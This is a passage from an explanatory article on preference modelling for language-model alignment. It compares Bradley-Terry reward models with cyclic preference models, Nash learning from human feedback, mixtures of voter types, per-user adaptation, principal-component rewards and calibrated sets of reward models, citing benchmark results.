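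The hybrid's lead over Bradley-Terry is more consistent, at 0.9 to 2.4 points, but it may partly reflect chance and the choice of settings. The Bradley-Terry model had only one version, while the table shows the best of several versions of each other method, chosen by test score. Removing single components from the larger hybrid changed its RewardBench 2 average by up to a point, and accuracy rose in two of six cases. Huang and colleagues also highlight a gain from 73.5% to 74.5% for the larger network on questions with several acceptable answers. The published percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid probably got one more right.

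### A game between two policies

Once a model can represent cycles, "write the answer with the highest score" no longer makes sense as a goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces it with a game. Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt, and a preference model predicts the vote between them. Each policy tries to win. With a KL penalty on both players, the goal is the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

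max over π, min over π′ of [P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

Without the penalty, the solution is a policy that wins at least half the votes against every other policy. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to choose among answers at random. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, and Brodkey and colleagues base their guarantees for groups on the same property.

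In the symmetric 70% cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C, and always writing B or C fails in the same way. The solution is to write each answer a third of the time:

| Opponent always writes | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

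The Bradley-Terry ranking of the same cycle depends on how often voters saw each pair, as shown earlier, but the even mix stays the same if the preference model has learned the win probabilities correctly.

When one answer beats all the others, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example, where 60% of voters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, it always chooses A, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Adding reworded copies of C doesn't change the lottery's choice, because A beats those too.

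A user who asks once sees one answer picked at random from the mix. In Condorcet's example, with three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle, everyone gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. The answer a user gets doesn't depend on that user's own preferences. The mix guarantees that a majority of voters wouldn't prefer some other policy. It also prevents any group from always getting its last choice, but only if the votes are symmetric. If 60% of people prefer A to B and the other 40% prefer B, the maximal lottery always picks A, and the minority never gets the answer it prefers.

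The guarantee can also lower average quality. Suppose A beats B in 90% of votes, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. The maximal lottery picks A 44% of the time, B 11% and C 44%, although C has the lowest average win probability. Always picking A would win 60% of votes against an answer drawn evenly from the three, compared with 50% for the mix. The lottery still mixes because A loses to C, and a policy's score in the game is its win rate against its strongest opponent. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that this makes Nash learning more pessimistic than training on a reward, and that it isn't always clear why a developer should want that. The best argument for Nash learning is its bound on distortion, described earlier.

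### What training on these models gained

In practice, developers approximate the game in rounds. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the preference model compares them with one another, and training makes the more successful answers more probable. Koriyama and Liang analyse a version in which the payoff is the log-odds instead of the win probability. If one score per answer explains all the votes, the solution is the same policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

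If the votes contain a small cyclic part, the first round of the procedure still matches RLHF in which each answer's reward is its average log-odds of being preferred to the starting policy's answers. The cyclic part affects the result only from the second round, and two rounds capture most of its effect. A developer who stops after one round therefore gains little from a model that can represent cycles.

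Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both prove that their training methods approach the solution, but the proofs apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep shifting from one answer to another between rounds even as the average settles. Using the average would mean storing every policy and picking one at random for each answer. Both teams instead tested each round's policy separately.

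Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with either a Bradley-Terry or a general preference model as the judge. They varied the judge's size, the training method and the number of rounds, which gave 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo picks the better of two answers. The models trained with the general preference model won more often in all 12, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But they also wrote longer answers in all 12, and language models that judge answers tend to favour longer ones. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, they did better in only 2 of the 12.

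Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the hybrid, using GPT-4o-mini as the AlpacaEval judge. After three rounds, the win rates corrected for length were:

| Preference model used in training | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| General preference model | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% |

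The last row comes from a schedule that, in the first round, doubles the weight of the score part and omits the cyclic part. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42, so the policy with the best results learned mostly from ordinary scores. Reversing the schedule to start with the cyclic part lowered the larger network's win rate to 38.7%. The benefit also shrank with the larger network, where the hybrid with fixed weights did no better than Bradley-Terry.

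### Learning types of voter

A policy that treats everyone alike can't fully satisfy people who want opposite things. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that chooses the answer based on the user's type can reach 1.

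A mixture model estimates types of voters from their votes. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating who belongs to each type and fitting a reward model for each type. Suppose one type prefers concise answers by a reward gap of 1, the other prefers detailed answers by the same amount, and the two types are equally common. Their pooled votes split 50–50, so a single reward model learns no preference between concise and detailed answers.

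Suppose a voter chose the concise answer in four of five comparisons. These votes are about 20 times as likely from the first type as from the second, so the voter has a 95% chance of belonging to the first. The method then refits both reward models, weighting this voter's choices by 0.95 for the first type and 0.05 for the second. It also updates its estimate of how common each type is, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

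If the voter had cast only one vote, the probability would be 73%, and that preference could not be linked to any other. Mixtures therefore need votes linked by voter, or rankings of three or more answers. The developer also has to choose the number of types, and different starting guesses can lead to different results. Training takes more compute as the number of types grows, unless the reward models share most of their parameters.

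Chidambaram and colleagues, who proved the limits described earlier on identifying types, combine this method with DPO to train a separate policy for each type. They then merge the policies into one that limits the largest loss to any type. The developer who chooses this approach gives a small type much more influence than it would have if each voter counted equally.

### Adapting to one person

Another approach adapts to each person instead of using the types. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a network on many people's choices. Given a few choices from someone new, the network predicts that person's next choice without further training.

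They argue that votes alone aren't enough for this, because they flatten strong preferences. Count a vote for the first answer as 1 and a vote for the second as −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's average vote is 0.76 when the reward gap is 2 and 0.96 when it is 4. The gap has doubled, but the average has barely moved. Response times can restore the difference, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, and in suitable units,

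average vote / average response time = 2 × reward gap.

Sun and colleagues call it fundamentally impossible to adapt to unseen preferences from votes alone, but their theorem covers only a one-layer network that applies a fixed linear rule. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can undo the flattening when one person has cast enough votes. However, the more flexible GPT-2 didn't learn to do this in their simulation. With votes alone, its accuracy was 92.5% for people similar to those in its training data and 69.4% for people with different preferences. With response times as well, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

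They also tested GPT-2 on data from a real experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. After 16 choices from people it had not seen in training, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. After 4 choices, response times added only 2.4 points. The network's inputs also included each person's earlier ratings of the foods, which a chatbot would not have. The theory also assumes that the response times and votes on each question are averages over several people with identical preferences, which a company adapting to one user can't collect.

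*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary votes with no record of who cast them. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the method subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. The method keeps the top 100 directions and uses each as a separate reward. One direction might correspond roughly to humour and another to safety.

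The method adapts to a new person without retraining the network. It measures how well each reward predicts 5 to 15 of that person's votes, then weights each reward in proportion to exp(−loss). A reward with a loss of 0.3 therefore counts about one and a half times as much as one with a loss of 0.7.

The directions depend little on what voters chose. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the difference between them but doesn't change its size in any direction. Votes affect the analysis only through an average that the method subtracts first, and through the embeddings if a reward model produced them. The directions therefore mostly reflect how the compared answers differ, whether or not people disagree about those differences. A person's own preferences enter almost entirely through the adaptation votes.

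Luo and colleagues tested this on comparisons judged by one of five criteria, such as humour or scientific rigour. They treated each criterion as a user and adapted to it using five votes. For comparison, they tried 100 random directions. The table shows the better result where they tried two kinds.

| Source of embeddings | Single reward | Random directions, adapted | Principal components, adapted |
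|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 2 billion parameters | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Language model, 9 billion parameters | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

With the smallest network, random directions produced more than two thirds of the improvement, so most of it came from adapting to the criterion rather than from finding good directions. Principal components helped in every row, most of all when the embeddings came from an ordinary language model. But someone who always judges by humour is much easier to learn about than a real person, whose preferences mix several qualities and whose votes contain mistakes.

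### Sets of reward models that match the vote

In 2025, Halpern and other researchers proposed a different use for multiple reward models. They train the models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration. In the 60–40 example, a set of five models would be calibrated if three ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. Each model can then train its own policy.

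This approach needs no voter identities or predefined groups, but it needs a measure of how divided people are on each pair. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so a developer would have to collect several or estimate the split from similar pairs.

Matching the vote shares doesn't guarantee that the models resemble real people, since populations with different favourites can produce the same shares. Calibration also treats mistaken votes as real preferences, so if 27% of the votes on a pair are mistakes, 27% of the models should learn to prefer the worse answer. Because each model ranks answers consistently, no set of them can match a cycle in which every answer beats the next with 70% of the votes.

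### What data each method needs, and who sets the weights

| Method | Data that ordinary pairwise sets usually lack | What decides how much each group counts |
|---|---|---|
| General preference model and hybrid | Votes on all the pairs in a cycle, if they are to learn one | How many votes each group cast |
| Nash learning | The same | How many votes each group cast |
| Nash learning with groups | Group membership, both in training and in use | The developer's list of groups |
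| Mixture of voter types | Several votes or a ranking from each voter | The developer's rule for combining types |
| Adaptation to a person | A few votes from each user, perhaps with response times | Each user's own votes |
| Principal components | 5 to 15 votes from each user | Each user's own votes |
| Calibrated set of reward models | Several votes on each pair | Shares of the vote, then the developer's rule for choosing a model |

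Dropping the single score does not correct an unrepresentative pool of voters. If high-income customers cast 80% of the votes on whether to mention the Pell Grant, a model that can represent cycles will learn the same 80–20 split as a Bradley-Terry model, and Nash learning will favor the majority's choice.

When a choice affects only one user, adapting to that user avoids weighing groups against one another. But it can't settle questions where a company wants the same behaviour for everyone, such as when to refuse a dangerous request. Someone also has to decide which preferences the chatbot may adapt to, because otherwise a user who consistently votes for flattery would get more of it.

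### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

One reason to keep the Bradley-Terry model is its simplicity. Choosing the best of many answers means picking the highest score, and standard training methods need only one number per answer. A developer using a model that allows cycles also needs a rule for cases where no answer beats all the others. Ranking answers by average win probability is an obvious choice, but it gives the Borda order, which Bradley-Terry already gives when all pairs are compared equally often.

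Saving computation is a weaker reason to prefer Bradley-Terry than it used to be. A network that reads answers in pairs needs much more computation as the number of answers grows, but the general preference model and the hybrid evaluate each answer only once, as Bradley-Terry does. The extra work they require is mostly choosing more settings, such as the length of the embedding.

The strongest reason to keep Bradley-Terry is that its replacements have gained little on ordinary data. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the general preference model improved on Bradley-Terry by at most 1.2 points, and with the larger network it showed no improvement on RewardBench 2. Models that can represent cycles also barely improved predictions of votes on Arena. These tests would miss a benefit that appears only when three answers to the same prompt form a cycle, because RewardBench items contain no cycles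 and Arena's scores average over prompts. But a developer would need some evidence that such cycles are common before accepting a more complicated model.

The case against assuming a single kind of voter is stronger, and dropping that assumption doesn't require giving up Bradley-Terry. The mixture in the example, Sun and colleagues' model of each person's votes, and the loss that Luo and colleagues use to weight their directions all rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, and they apply it to one person or one type of voter at a time. Random error is a more plausible explanation for inconsistent votes within one person or type than across a whole population.
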